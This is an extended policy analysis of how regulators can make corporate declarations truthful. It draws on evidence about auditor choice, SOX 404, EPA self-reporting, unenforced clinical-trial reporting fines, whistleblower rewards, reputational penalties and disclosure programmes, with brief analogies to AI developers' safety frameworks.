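Companies have reasonable arguments for choosing and paying their own auditors. A financial auditor may need months to learn a large bank's books, and assigning auditors at random every year would waste that knowledge. A company may also show more to an auditor it trusts. And company money pays for checks that a regulator could not afford. Gujarat's regulator, for example, oversees about 20,000 plants.

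Reputation also gives some auditors a reason to be honest. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation works better when a few large firms dominate the market, because each has more to lose from a scandal. In a separate study, they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. But Enron's auditor was among the largest in the world, so a valuable reputation is not enough without oversight.

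Most of these arguments concern who has the expertise and who bears the cost. A regulator can accept them and still take away the company's power to reward a favourable report. The regulator has four decisions to make, and their order matters because a bad early choice makes the later ones harder.

The regulator, or a body independent of the declarer, should assign the auditor from a list of qualified firms. If the work takes a long time to learn, the assignment can last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits. If only a few people have the necessary skill, choosing among them at random will not make them independent, and the regulator may have to pay to train more.

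Declarers can fund audits without paying their own auditors directly. A regulator could charge every plant a levy and pay auditors a fixed fee from the proceeds. The Gujarat experiment paid auditors from a pool of funds raised for the study, so it provides no evidence on how plants would react to a levy. The fee must also cover the cost of the work. If sampling costs 26,000 rupees and the fee is 20,000, even an independent auditor will be tempted to skip the sampling.

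Someone who does not compete with the checker for clients should repeat a random sample of its work, as the engineering colleges did. Safety judgements are harder to recheck than pollution readings, but the regulator can give a second panel the same evidence, without revealing the first panel's answer, and see how often the two disagree. Honest experts will sometimes disagree, but if the panels that makers choose are nearly always the more lenient, the makers' choice is probably affecting the result.

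A company should not be able to end an audit of its own declaration because the audit is going badly. Under FDA's voluntary system, a maker that dislikes the agency's questions can ask FDA to stop evaluating a substance and still keep selling it. The 2026 proposal would partly close this loophole, because a company that asked FDA to stop would not have met its duty to notify. A regulator that uses private auditors could apply the same principle by treating an abandoned audit as if it had never been done, and by privately asking the departing auditor why it ended.

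## Penalties, leniency and insiders: the record in securities law

Even if an honest auditor shows that a declaration is false, the declarer has little to fear unless a penalty follows. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because their regulator was willing to cut off their utilities. Executives can face much harsher penalties under American securities law, including prison. Since 2004, the law has also required listed companies to make an unusual declaration about the state of their own safeguards.

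Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, requires managers to assess each year whether the company's internal controls over its accounts are effective. Internal controls are routines that catch errors and theft, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment may not also record it. Managers must report any material weakness they find, meaning a flaw serious enough that a major misstatement could go uncaught. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. Separately, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison.

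A section 404 report resembles an AI developer's account of how well its safety framework is working. Both describe precautions, and outsiders can seldom tell whether they are sound. A false report can also look true for years, because a bad control may do no visible damage in that time.

### Weak controls that companies called effective

Researchers cannot directly count the weaknesses that companies fail to report. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, started with restatements, which are formal corrections to published accounts. They selected companies whose errors arose from weak controls, then read the section 404 reports that had accompanied the original accounts.

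Rice and Weber found that only 32.4 percent of these companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time. Since every company in the sample had one, this suggests that companies were becoming less likely to report the weaknesses they had. Companies in general were also reporting fewer weaknesses than in the law's first years, but that may not mean their controls had improved.

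Some companies that didn't report a weakness may not have known about it. But companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report one, and that need gives a company a reason to hide a weakness without making it harder to find. Large companies also reported less often, as did companies that paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. Companies with new managers or a new auditor reported more often, perhaps because newcomers can blame the weakness on their predecessors.

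The 32.4 percent figure applies only to companies that restated their accounts, and the rate among all companies with weak controls could be higher or lower. A company that reports a weakness and fixes it in time may never need to restate, so the sample misses some companies that reported honestly. It also misses companies whose weaknesses nobody discovered.

If the general rate were similar, investors would learn very little from a clean report. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness, 32 of those 100 report it, and no sound company reports one by mistake. The 968 clean reports would include 68 from companies with a material weakness. An investor who reads a clean report should lower the estimated risk of a material weakness from 10 percent to 7 percent.

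### What happened to the companies that warned

If the law worked as intended, companies that had wrongly called their controls effective would fare worse once this was discovered. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) tested this on 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. Of the 525, 314 acknowledged when restating that their controls had been weak.

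The companies that had warned investors generally fared worse. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* gives these differences:

| Outcome | How much more likely if the company had warned |
|---|---|
| Enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | about 6 percent |
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10 percent |
| New chief executive or chief financial officer within a year | 15 to 26 percent |
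| New auditor | 6 to 9 percent |

The comparison adjusts for the size and duration of the misstatement and for the fall in the share price. The pattern was the same among companies with evidence of deliberate misstatement. The evidence on SEC action is weaker than the rest.

Rice and colleagues think the explanation is deniability. An executive who called the controls effective can still plead ignorance later, but one who reported a weakness can hardly do so, which gives lawyers and regulators an easier case. Companies that later had to restate their accounts were therefore safer if they had not reported a weakness, the opposite of what the law intended.

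The study does not settle whether reporting a weakness was a bad decision overall, because it leaves out companies that reported one, fixed it and never had to restate. The companies that warned may also have had worse problems that the adjustments missed. A board that learns of a weakness has good reason to replace its managers, so the law's supporters might welcome some of the turnover. The evidence is firmer that companies with false reports fared no worse than those that warned on any of the four measures. In terms of the condition for honesty set out earlier, the extra penalty for the false statement was close to zero.

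Rice and colleagues call for stricter enforcement but concede that it would be difficult, because the effectiveness of a control is a matter of judgement. Managers can also respond to judgement-based rules by perfecting the paperwork. Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that companies had unintentionally come to design controls for "auditability rather than effectiveness", which helps explain why restatements remain common. This is a critic's view rather than a measured result, but food safety plans carry the same risk.

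### How large a discount a confession needs

A regulator can encourage companies to confess by lowering the penalty for those that do, instead of raising the penalty for silence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard analysis. Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million and the chance of detection is 20 percent. Staying silent then costs a company $2 million on average, so the regulator has to cut the fine by at least 80 percent, to $2 million or less, before the company will confess.

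Such a discount need not weaken deterrence, because a company considering a violation expects to lose $2 million whether it plans to confess or stay silent. The discount also saves the regulator work. If 1,000 companies have broken a rule, the regulator needs 200 investigations to give each a 20 percent chance of detection. If 300 confess, it needs only 140 to maintain that chance for the other 700. Confessors exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

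The $2 million limit applies to all losses from a confession, including those from lawsuits and lost jobs. If a confession leads to $3 million in damages claims, a company will stay silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine. An executive with a material weakness to report is in roughly the same position. Section 404 sets no fine for admitting one, but the admission gives other people grounds to act.

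The calculation also assumes that the company knows about its violation. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, consider companies that have to investigate to find out. An internal investigation may raise the chance that a regulator learns of the violation, for instance by giving a disgruntled employee something to report. Suppose the chance of detection is 5 percent if the company never investigates and 20 percent once a report is on file. A company that never investigates faces an average loss of $500,000. If it would have to pay $2 million after finding and confessing the violation, it does better not to investigate. To make investigating worthwhile, the regulator would have to charge less than $500,000 for a confessed violation, and less still if the investigation itself is expensive.

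Companies also differ in how likely they are to get caught, and each may learn its own odds only after the violation. If half face a 10 percent chance of detection and half a 30 percent chance, a $2 million charge for self-reporting attracts only the second half. A $1 million charge would attract everyone, but it would also make breaking the rule cheaper for the companies more likely to get caught. Feess and Walzl show in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* that when the odds are spread evenly over a range, the best discount gets smaller as the range gets wider. A regulator may therefore have to accept that the violators least likely to be caught will never come forward.

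### Confessions to the environmental regulator

EPA has offered this kind of leniency since 1995 under its Audit Policy, which Toffel and Short (2007) describe in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*. A facility must disclose a violation promptly, correct it and take steps to prevent another. In return, EPA reduces or waives the penalty and gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy does not apply to repeated violations or to those that caused serious harm.

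Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had shipped hazardous waste illegally or failed to install pollution controls, while others had only neglected a form or a label. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy over two years with 551 others whose violations EPA or other authorities had discovered. Companies tended to use the policy more for failures to report than for the more serious emissions and permit violations.

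The terms help to explain this. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the leniency covers the part of the fine that reflects the gravity of the offence, but not the part that recovers the company's economic gain. A factory that saved $2 million by running without a filter would still owe that money after confessing, and would have to buy the filter too. A company that forgot a form has gained almost nothing, so it would owe very little after confessing. EPA has a good reason to take back the gain, since otherwise a company could profit by violating first and confessing later, but the policy therefore works best for minor offences.

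Studies have reached different conclusions about whether inspections lead to more self-reporting. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if EPA had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for extra scrutiny. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no such effect, perhaps because it compared disclosers only with companies that the authorities had caught. Many of those companies were presumably caught through inspections, so disclosers would not stand out as heavily inspected even if inspections had prompted them to report.

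In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less, which would usually reduce recorded violations even if conduct had not improved. But an earlier version of the paper also found fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which lighter inspection is less likely to explain.

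The earlier version found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean past records and none among those with a history of violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) similarly found that, among facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to carry out their promises. Facilities were more likely to do so when they and their competitors were under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

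So a threat can produce more confessions but fewer sincere ones. For example, EPA once wrote to small steel mills, urging them to report violations before it stepped up inspections of their industry. A mill that replied may have been ready to reform or may have wanted to avoid trouble that year. The regulator learns of real violations either way, but it should be slow to reward a previously poor performer with fewer inspections. These studies compare facilities that chose to confess with others that did not, so some of those that improved may have been planning to do so anyway.

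### Fines that nobody pays

Leniency is worth little if nobody expects to face the full penalty. US law on clinical trials is an extreme case. Since 2007, it has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completion. Sponsors have most reason to withhold unfavourable results, and doctors who never see those results may think a treatment works better than it does. The maximum fine, originally $10,000 a day, is now $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*. A sponsor fined at that rate for a year would owe about $5.5 million.

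By 2026 FDA had never imposed such a fine, and since 2013 it had sent 232 preliminary notices but only eight formal notices of noncompliance, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The official list on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page has a column for the penalty amount, which is empty for all eight.

Many sponsors report trial results late or never. An early study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that 13.4 percent of trials had results within a year of completion and 38.3 percent had them by September 2013. The law probably did not require results from some of these trials, including an estimated 45 percent of the industry-funded ones. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined trials covered by stricter rules in force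 since 2017. Sponsors reported 41 percent of these on time (Cardiac Interventions Today, *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail*, 2020), and 64 percent when late reports are included (InSight+, *Reporting trial results*). FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results.

DeVito and colleagues attribute the poor compliance to a lack of enforcement. That is plausible, but there is no comparison group of sponsors who faced real fines. Differences between sponsors suggest other causes as well. The US government's own trials were the least likely to be reported on time. Companies reported more reliably than universities and hospitals, although companies and universities had equally little reason to fear a fine. Companies probably have more staff for the paperwork. They also have to certify that they have met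 the reporting rules when they apply to sell a drug, which gives them a reason to comply even without fines.

The procedure gives a sponsor little reason to report on time. FDA first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal one, and can impose a fine only if the sponsor takes no adequate corrective action within 30 days of the second. A sponsor can therefore report years late, wait for a notice and still pay nothing. Norwegian importers could likewise expect a warning before any penalty.

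The letters do seem to work on those who receive them. The campaign group UAEM, which wants FDA to impose fines, says the formal notices have been highly successful in producing compliance, but FDA has sent few of them. On 30 March 2026 it instead sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, linked to over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Till Bruckner, founder of the transparency group TranspariMED, predicted that this would bring hundreds of missing results to light, because similar reminders had worked in Europe. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) lists losing track of deadlines among the common failings. A reminder helps a sponsor with that problem, but not a company that is deliberately hiding a failed trial, because it already knows the deadline.

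The FDA has rejected a petition to start imposing fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The size of the maximum fine may partly explain its reluctance. Two of the eight formal notices went to individual doctors, and an agency will hesitate to demand millions of dollars from a doctor over a missing form. Sponsors would have more reason to expect to pay a modest fine that fell due automatically after the deadline.

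### Employees who know the truth

Regulators can punish only the false statements they learn about, and employees often know of them first. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed roughly 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Journalists and industry-specific regulators also uncovered more than the SEC did. The study covers only exposed frauds, so it cannot show who would be best at detecting those that stay hidden.

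Employees had strong reasons to keep quiet. In 82 percent of the cases with a named whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities. A reward can offset some of that loss. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American health care, so the Act covers many frauds in that industry. Employees revealed 41 percent of the health care frauds in the study, compared with 14 percent in industries without such rewards. Hospitals may have more staff who can recognise a false bill, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

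In 2010 Congress extended rewards to securities law generally. The SEC now pays a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. Berger and Lee, in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), compared companies newly subject to rewards with companies that similar state laws already covered. Accounting fraud became less likely in the first group. This is good evidence that rewards can change conduct as well as expose it, although researchers cannot observe undetected fraud and have to estimate its likelihood from a company's accounts.

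Rewards of this type depend on fines. A researcher who knew that her employer was hiding a trial result would get nothing from a share of the FDA's penalties, because there have been none. Where a false declaration leads to no large financial sanction, the regulator would have to pay a fixed sum or rely on protection from dismissal. An employee also needs something definite to report, and can much more easily show that a company skipped a promised test than that its controls were not "effective".

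### Vaguer promises

Companies choose much of the wording of their declarations, and one way to avoid making a false statement is to make a vague one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. A company that promises to delete customers' data after 30 days therefore takes a legal risk that it could largely avoid by promising to keep the data "as long as necessary", which is a very hard promise to break.

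The best evidence on how the law treats vague wording comes from risk factors, the section of an annual report in which a listed company warns investors what could go wrong. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that courts and the SEC were less likely to fault long, standardised warnings than short, specific ones. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to add general warnings, even though investors gain more from specific ones. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices reacted more strongly to risk factors with more names, numbers and places.

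But liability does not always make companies vaguer. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) studied companies' risk warnings before and after the SEC made them compulsory in 2005. While the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of lawsuits gave more warnings, updated them more and wrote them more readably. These companies had something to gain from good warnings, because American law protects a company's forecasts from some lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them.

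The threat of a lawsuit encourages companies to add warnings, which protect them, and to promise less, because promises expose them to liability. Some of the added warnings are padding. A safety framework is mostly a set of promises. When a law penalises developers for departing from their own frameworks, as California's does, the developer that promises the most faces the greatest risk of a penalty, so developers have a reason to leave out the thresholds and deadlines that an outsider could check. Regulators can counter this by prescribing what a framework must contain and treating a missing threshold as a violation in itself.

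## When readers can make a bad or false declaration costly

A declarer caught lying can lose trade or standing as well as pay a fine. In the condition for honesty, this loss of trade or standing is R, and it depends on who reads the declaration. The threat of this loss deters lying only if someone who understands the declaration can withhold something the declarer needs. Customers can stop buying, lenders can charge more, and regulators can refuse a licence. Neighbours usually have no trade to withdraw, but they can oppose a factory's next permit. Journalists have little to withhold themselves and matter mainly because they reach people who can withhold something.

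### The price of a lost reputation

Researchers usually estimate reputational losses by measuring how far a company's market value falls when news of misconduct breaks. They subtract every part of the fall that has another explanation and attribute the rest to lost reputation.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to companies that American authorities had accused of misrepresenting their accounts. They collected all 585 federal enforcement actions of this kind from 1978 to 2002 and had the necessary data for 384 of the companies. Their calculation was

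reputational loss = total fall in value − fines − lawsuit settlements − correction of inflated accounts.

The correction is there because false accounts make a company look more valuable than it is. Suppose investors value a company at 1.5 times its assets, and its managers report assets of $110 million when it has $100 million. Investors will pay $165 million for a company worth $150 million. The extra $15 million disappears when the truth comes out, even if nobody thinks worse of the company.

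The companies lost 38 percent of their market value on average. Correcting the accounts explained 24.5 percent of the total loss, and fines and settlements 8.8 percent. The remaining 66.6 percent, over 7.5 times the legal penalties, was lost reputation. This part of the loss reflects investors' expectation that the companies would lose sales and get worse terms from lenders and suppliers.

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and, on average, another $3.08 when the misconduct came to light. At that rate, inflating the accounts loses money for shareholders if the chance of exposure is above about 25 percent. If legal penalties were the only extra cost, the threshold would be about 74 percent. Managers who decide to lie may gain much more than shareholders do, so these figures describe the company's incentives better than the managers'.

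The estimate of lost reputation is what remains after other losses are subtracted, so it includes costs that few people would call reputational, such as the time managers spend on the investigation. Any other bad news that investors learned on the same days would inflate it further. The multiple of 7.5 is high partly because the legal penalties were low, as regulators had fined only 47 of the 585 companies. A later study of a large sample of corporate lawsuits found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

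These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that companies fared no worse for wrongly calling their financial controls effective. All the companies in that comparison had misstated their accounts, including the ones that had warned about their controls. Investors care a great deal about false profits, so a false statement about controls may add little to the damage.

Companies that break environmental law seem to lose much less. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, and measured share prices over two days around the first press report, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Share prices fell significantly, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so little or none of the loss could be attributed to reputation.

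Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They also applied it to more recent violations and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market values. If fines provide nearly all of the discipline, a regulator has to raise them as companies grow.

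### Why harm to strangers costs less

The usual explanation for the difference is third-party harm. A lender who relied on a company's false accounts has reason to charge it more next time. But a driver who learns that a refinery has polluted a river can still buy the same petrol at the same price, and the people downstream may not be the refinery's customers.

Accounting fraud and pollution also differ in what they suggest about a firm's managers. A chemical spill may be an accident, but false accounts suggest that the managers are dishonest, which should worry anyone who deals with them. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, made a closer comparison by studying only misconduct that British financial regulators had penalised. Some of it harmed the firms' own customers or investors, and some harmed outsiders, as when a bank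 fails to prevent money laundering.

Share price reactions to enforcement are easier to measure cleanly in British cases from 2001 to January 2011 than in American ones. American enforcement actions took more than four years on average, and news came out in stages. British regulators announced nothing until a case was over and then published the penalty at once, and shareholders hardly ever sued. Armour and colleagues could therefore compare a single share price reaction with a known fine.

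The average reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but firms suffered one only when their misconduct harmed customers or investors. When a firm had harmed third parties, the announcement had no effect on its share price. Armour and colleagues concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much greater penalties for third-party harm.

In the earlier example of a $5 million lie with a 10 percent chance of a penalty, the penalty and lost business together had to exceed $50 million. If customers would withdraw $40 million of business in response, a fine a little over $10 million is enough. If the victims are strangers and the customers do nothing, the fine alone has to exceed $50 million.

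Most of this evidence is about misconduct in general, and only some of the companies had lied. A company that falsifies its pollution figures might suffer more than one that only pollutes, because customers may wonder what else it has falsified. An average over all environmental violations cannot show whether this is true.

### Investors as readers

Investors have the motive and the means to react to declarations about a company's finances. Since 1934, American law had required companies listed on stock exchanges to publish financial information. In 1964, Congress extended the requirement to large companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers instead of an exchange). *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that shares in the most affected companies gained about 3.5 percent more than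 expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. A shorter version in the magazine *Regulation* judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the cost of compliance. *Mandated Disclosure and Stock Returns* (Ferrell, 2007) found that over-the-counter share prices also became much less volatile.

If unravelling had worked, the good companies would have disclosed already and the law would have added little. It may have failed because a company cannot easily commit to future disclosure. A company may publish its accounts in a good year, but investors know that it could stop in a bad one. A legal duty removes that option, which makes the shares worth more even to investors who already like the latest figures. The price rise shows that investors valued the new declarations, but it does not show that the declarations were accurate.

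Investors also reacted when EPA published the first Toxics Release Inventory in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies reporting the data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Newspapers were more likely to write about the releases of companies with high figures. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries.

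Cohen himself later warned against assuming that investors punished polluters and the polluters reformed in response, an explanation that is hard to reconcile with the absence of a reputational penalty for environmental violations. In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, Cohen (2001) noted that investors may simply have expected the companies to pay for pollution control, clean-up or fines. Executives at the worst-hit companies may have expected the same costs and cut their emissions to avoid them, without caring about the share price. Some of the cuts may also have existed only on paper.

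The reason share prices fell matters to a regulator who wants to copy the Inventory. If they fell because investors expected stricter enforcement, publishing the same figures in a country with a weak environmental agency would have much less effect. For this reason, Cohen argued that we can't assume one disclosure programme's success will carry over to another unless we know why the first one worked.

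### Neighbours and newspapers

Neighbours have the strongest interest in a factory's pollution, and house prices are one way to see whether they use the figures. If buyers learn that a nearby plant releases more than they thought, they should offer less for the house. Earlier studies had found that the Inventory did not influence households, but Sanders studied the heavily polluting industries that EPA added in 1998 and found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution when the new figures appeared. People living beside a power station already know that it pollutes, but they may not know how much.

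The evidence on house prices is therefore mixed, and even a clear price reaction would do little to discipline the plant, because the homeowner bears the loss when a house sells for less. There was also a delay in publishing the figures. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland note that the added industries had to start reporting in 1998 but that the data became public only in 2000.

Neighbours have more influence when they act together, as they did over fracking, which extracts oil and gas by pumping fluid into deep rock. From about 2010, many American states made drillers disclose each newly fractured well's location, its operator and the chemicals in the fluid. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) tested whether these rules reduced water pollution, using records of 154,324 wells in 16 states and more than 325,000 measurements of surface water taken between 2006 and 2019.

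The measurements covered bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which are highly concentrated in fracking wastewater. States introduced the rules at different times, so the study could compare changes in watersheds that had fracking with changes in nearby ones that did not. After disclosure became compulsory, concentrations fell by 9 to 14 percent, although the result for bromide was generally not statistically significant. These readings did not come from the drillers' declarations, so false reporting by drillers cannot explain the fall.

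Several checks make it more likely that the disclosure rules caused the improvement. Concentrations did not fall significantly in areas with only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover. Other measures of water quality, which would reflect a general fall in economic activity, did not show the same decline. Pollution normally spikes three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater, and those spikes shrank by 22 percent. Spills also became less frequent. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but most of the improvement apparently came from handling wastewater more carefully.

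A driller's customers had no more reason to react than a refinery's. Readers also could not easily trace river pollution to one company, because several might be drilling in the same watershed. Bonetti and colleagues attribute the change to public pressure. Soon after the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, local campaign groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Concentrations fell further in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and in areas where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells.

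Counties with newspapers and campaigners may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution. For instance, their officials may inspect wells more often. But disclosure may be partly responsible for those inspections, because local groups can use it to press regulators for them. Protesters could also threaten drillers' permission to keep operating, and some were calling for outright bans. A regulator can strengthen this kind of pressure by publishing declarations before a permit hearing, when neighbours can formally object.

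The fracking study does not test whether drillers listed their chemicals truthfully. A well's location and its operator's name are easy to verify, and local people may have needed only those to know whom to watch.

### Customers who cannot leave

Tap water is a difficult case for the idea that readers must be able to withhold something, because few customers can change their water supplier and almost none can do without water. The 1996 amendments to the US Safe Drinking Water Act required community water suppliers to send or make available an annual report listing any violations of water standards, starting with reports covering 1998.

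Water suppliers still improved. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger ones, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30 to 44 percent.

*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), a national study, changed the interpretation of that result. The law requires more publicity from larger suppliers. Those with up to 500 customers need only provide a report on request. Those with up to 9,999 must publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with 10,000 or more must mail it. Those with at least 100,000 must also put it online. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead matched similar suppliers that faced different requirements and compared their violations between 1990 and 2001.

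Disclosure reduced violations of health standards by around 33 percent, and the effect lasted for at least the four years the data covered. Whether suppliers disclosed mattered more than how they did it. Mailing and online publication may have helped a little more, but the evidence for that was less reliable. The Massachusetts study had too few suppliers in each size group to separate the effects of the methods.

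Baker and colleagues doubt that customers forced the improvement. A household that distrusts its tap water can drink bottled water, but drinking accounts for perhaps 3 percent of the water it uses, so the supplier loses almost no sales. Customers could instead complain to local politicians, but then we might expect a stronger response in richer or more politically active places, and the effect did not vary with customers' income, race or political affiliation.

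They think the most likely explanation is that preparing the report taught suppliers about their own problems and led them to change their procedures, but they could not test this directly because they had no data on those procedures. This would resemble the effect on the chief executives who first paid attention to their factories' total pollution when they had to sign the figures. Cohen describes a similar effect among competitors, whose environmental managers told him they studied rivals' toxics reports to see how their own company ranked.

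A declaration can therefore improve conduct even if no outsider punishes anyone. But learning gives a declarer no reason to be truthful, and a supplier that dislikes reporting violations can look for fewer of them. An earlier study found that some suppliers took water samples in ways meant to avoid detecting violations. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally, because the necessary records were on paper at more than 46,000 suppliers. They could rule out that suppliers had reduced bacterial violations by adding more disinfectant, which produces chemicals that may cause cancer, because violations involving those chemicals did not rise as bacterial violations fell.

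The official figures are also incomplete, since government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health violations to EPA. If the missing cases are spread evenly, they make the effect harder to detect but do not create a false one. But if suppliers or states became less willing to record violations after 1998, some of the apparent improvement would not be real.

### Raw data and simplified data

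A reader with the power to act still has to understand the declaration. Cohen thought the public had little use for large amounts of raw emissions data and wanted a few simple answers. Even securities analysts made little use of the data, because its format was not suited to judging a company's performance.

Newspapers, campaign groups and rating companies can help interpret disclosures. Cohen cites a study that found toxic releases fell more in states where environmental organisations had more members. This is only a correlation, and people who join such groups may also vote for stricter regulation. In the fracking study, water quality improved further when FracFocus, the central website for the disclosures, made the information easier to obtain. The disclosure rules were already in effect by then, so this is better evidence that access itself matters.

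Simplifying the data also gives companies new ways to look good. A company near the top of a list of polluters could sell its dirtiest operation and buy the same materials from the new owner. The company's figure would fall, but the operation would continue to pollute. Whoever produces the ranking needs to track changes in ownership as well as emissions.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

The letter grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows have been as influential as any simplified disclosure. The county introduced them in January 1998. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, diners had become more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. *Full Disclosure* relied on the Los Angeles evidence when it rated the grades highly effective.

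Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades, from New York City to South Korea. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the adoption debates they identified. The three researchers had planned to build on the Los Angeles study with a randomised trial in Seattle. But food poisoning admissions vary so erratically that they wondered how the study had detected a 20 percent change, and they went back to its data.

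The original study used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, well before the grades were introduced. Southern California had just had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. The main source appears to have been a single egg ranch that produced about 4.5 million eggs in six months (Handan-Nader and Ho 2019, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*). The ranch began pasteurising its eggs, and the state tightened its safety programme for egg producers.

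The outbreak had not reached northern California, so that region had no similar peak to recover from. Comparing Los Angeles with the whole state therefore made the recovery look like an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found the same apparent effect.

The statistical model also used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers and appendicitis, as a further comparison, and wrongly assumed that outside Los Angeles they followed the same trend as food poisoning. Food poisoning was falling while the other illnesses were rising, and the model attributed part of that general difference to the grades. Correcting this reduced the estimated effect by more than a third. When Ho and colleagues also used the rest of southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

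Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply. They accepted that the corrected model was more trustworthy and that the decline in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the decline elsewhere in southern California. They still found a pronounced decline compared with central and northern California, and suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

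Handan-Nader and Ho gave several reasons to doubt this. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and inspectors needed months to visit Los Angeles County's 20,000 or more restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared gradually and spread outwards from there. Instead, the estimated effect was the same size across the whole region in the first three months. When they added only two earlier years of data, they also found that Los Angeles and northern California had already been following different trends before the grades began.

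The re-analysis is more convincing than the reply, so regulators should stop citing the 20 percent figure. The grades may still have prevented some illness, but the re-analysis removes the main evidence that they did, and therefore much of the support for the high rating in *Full Disclosure*.

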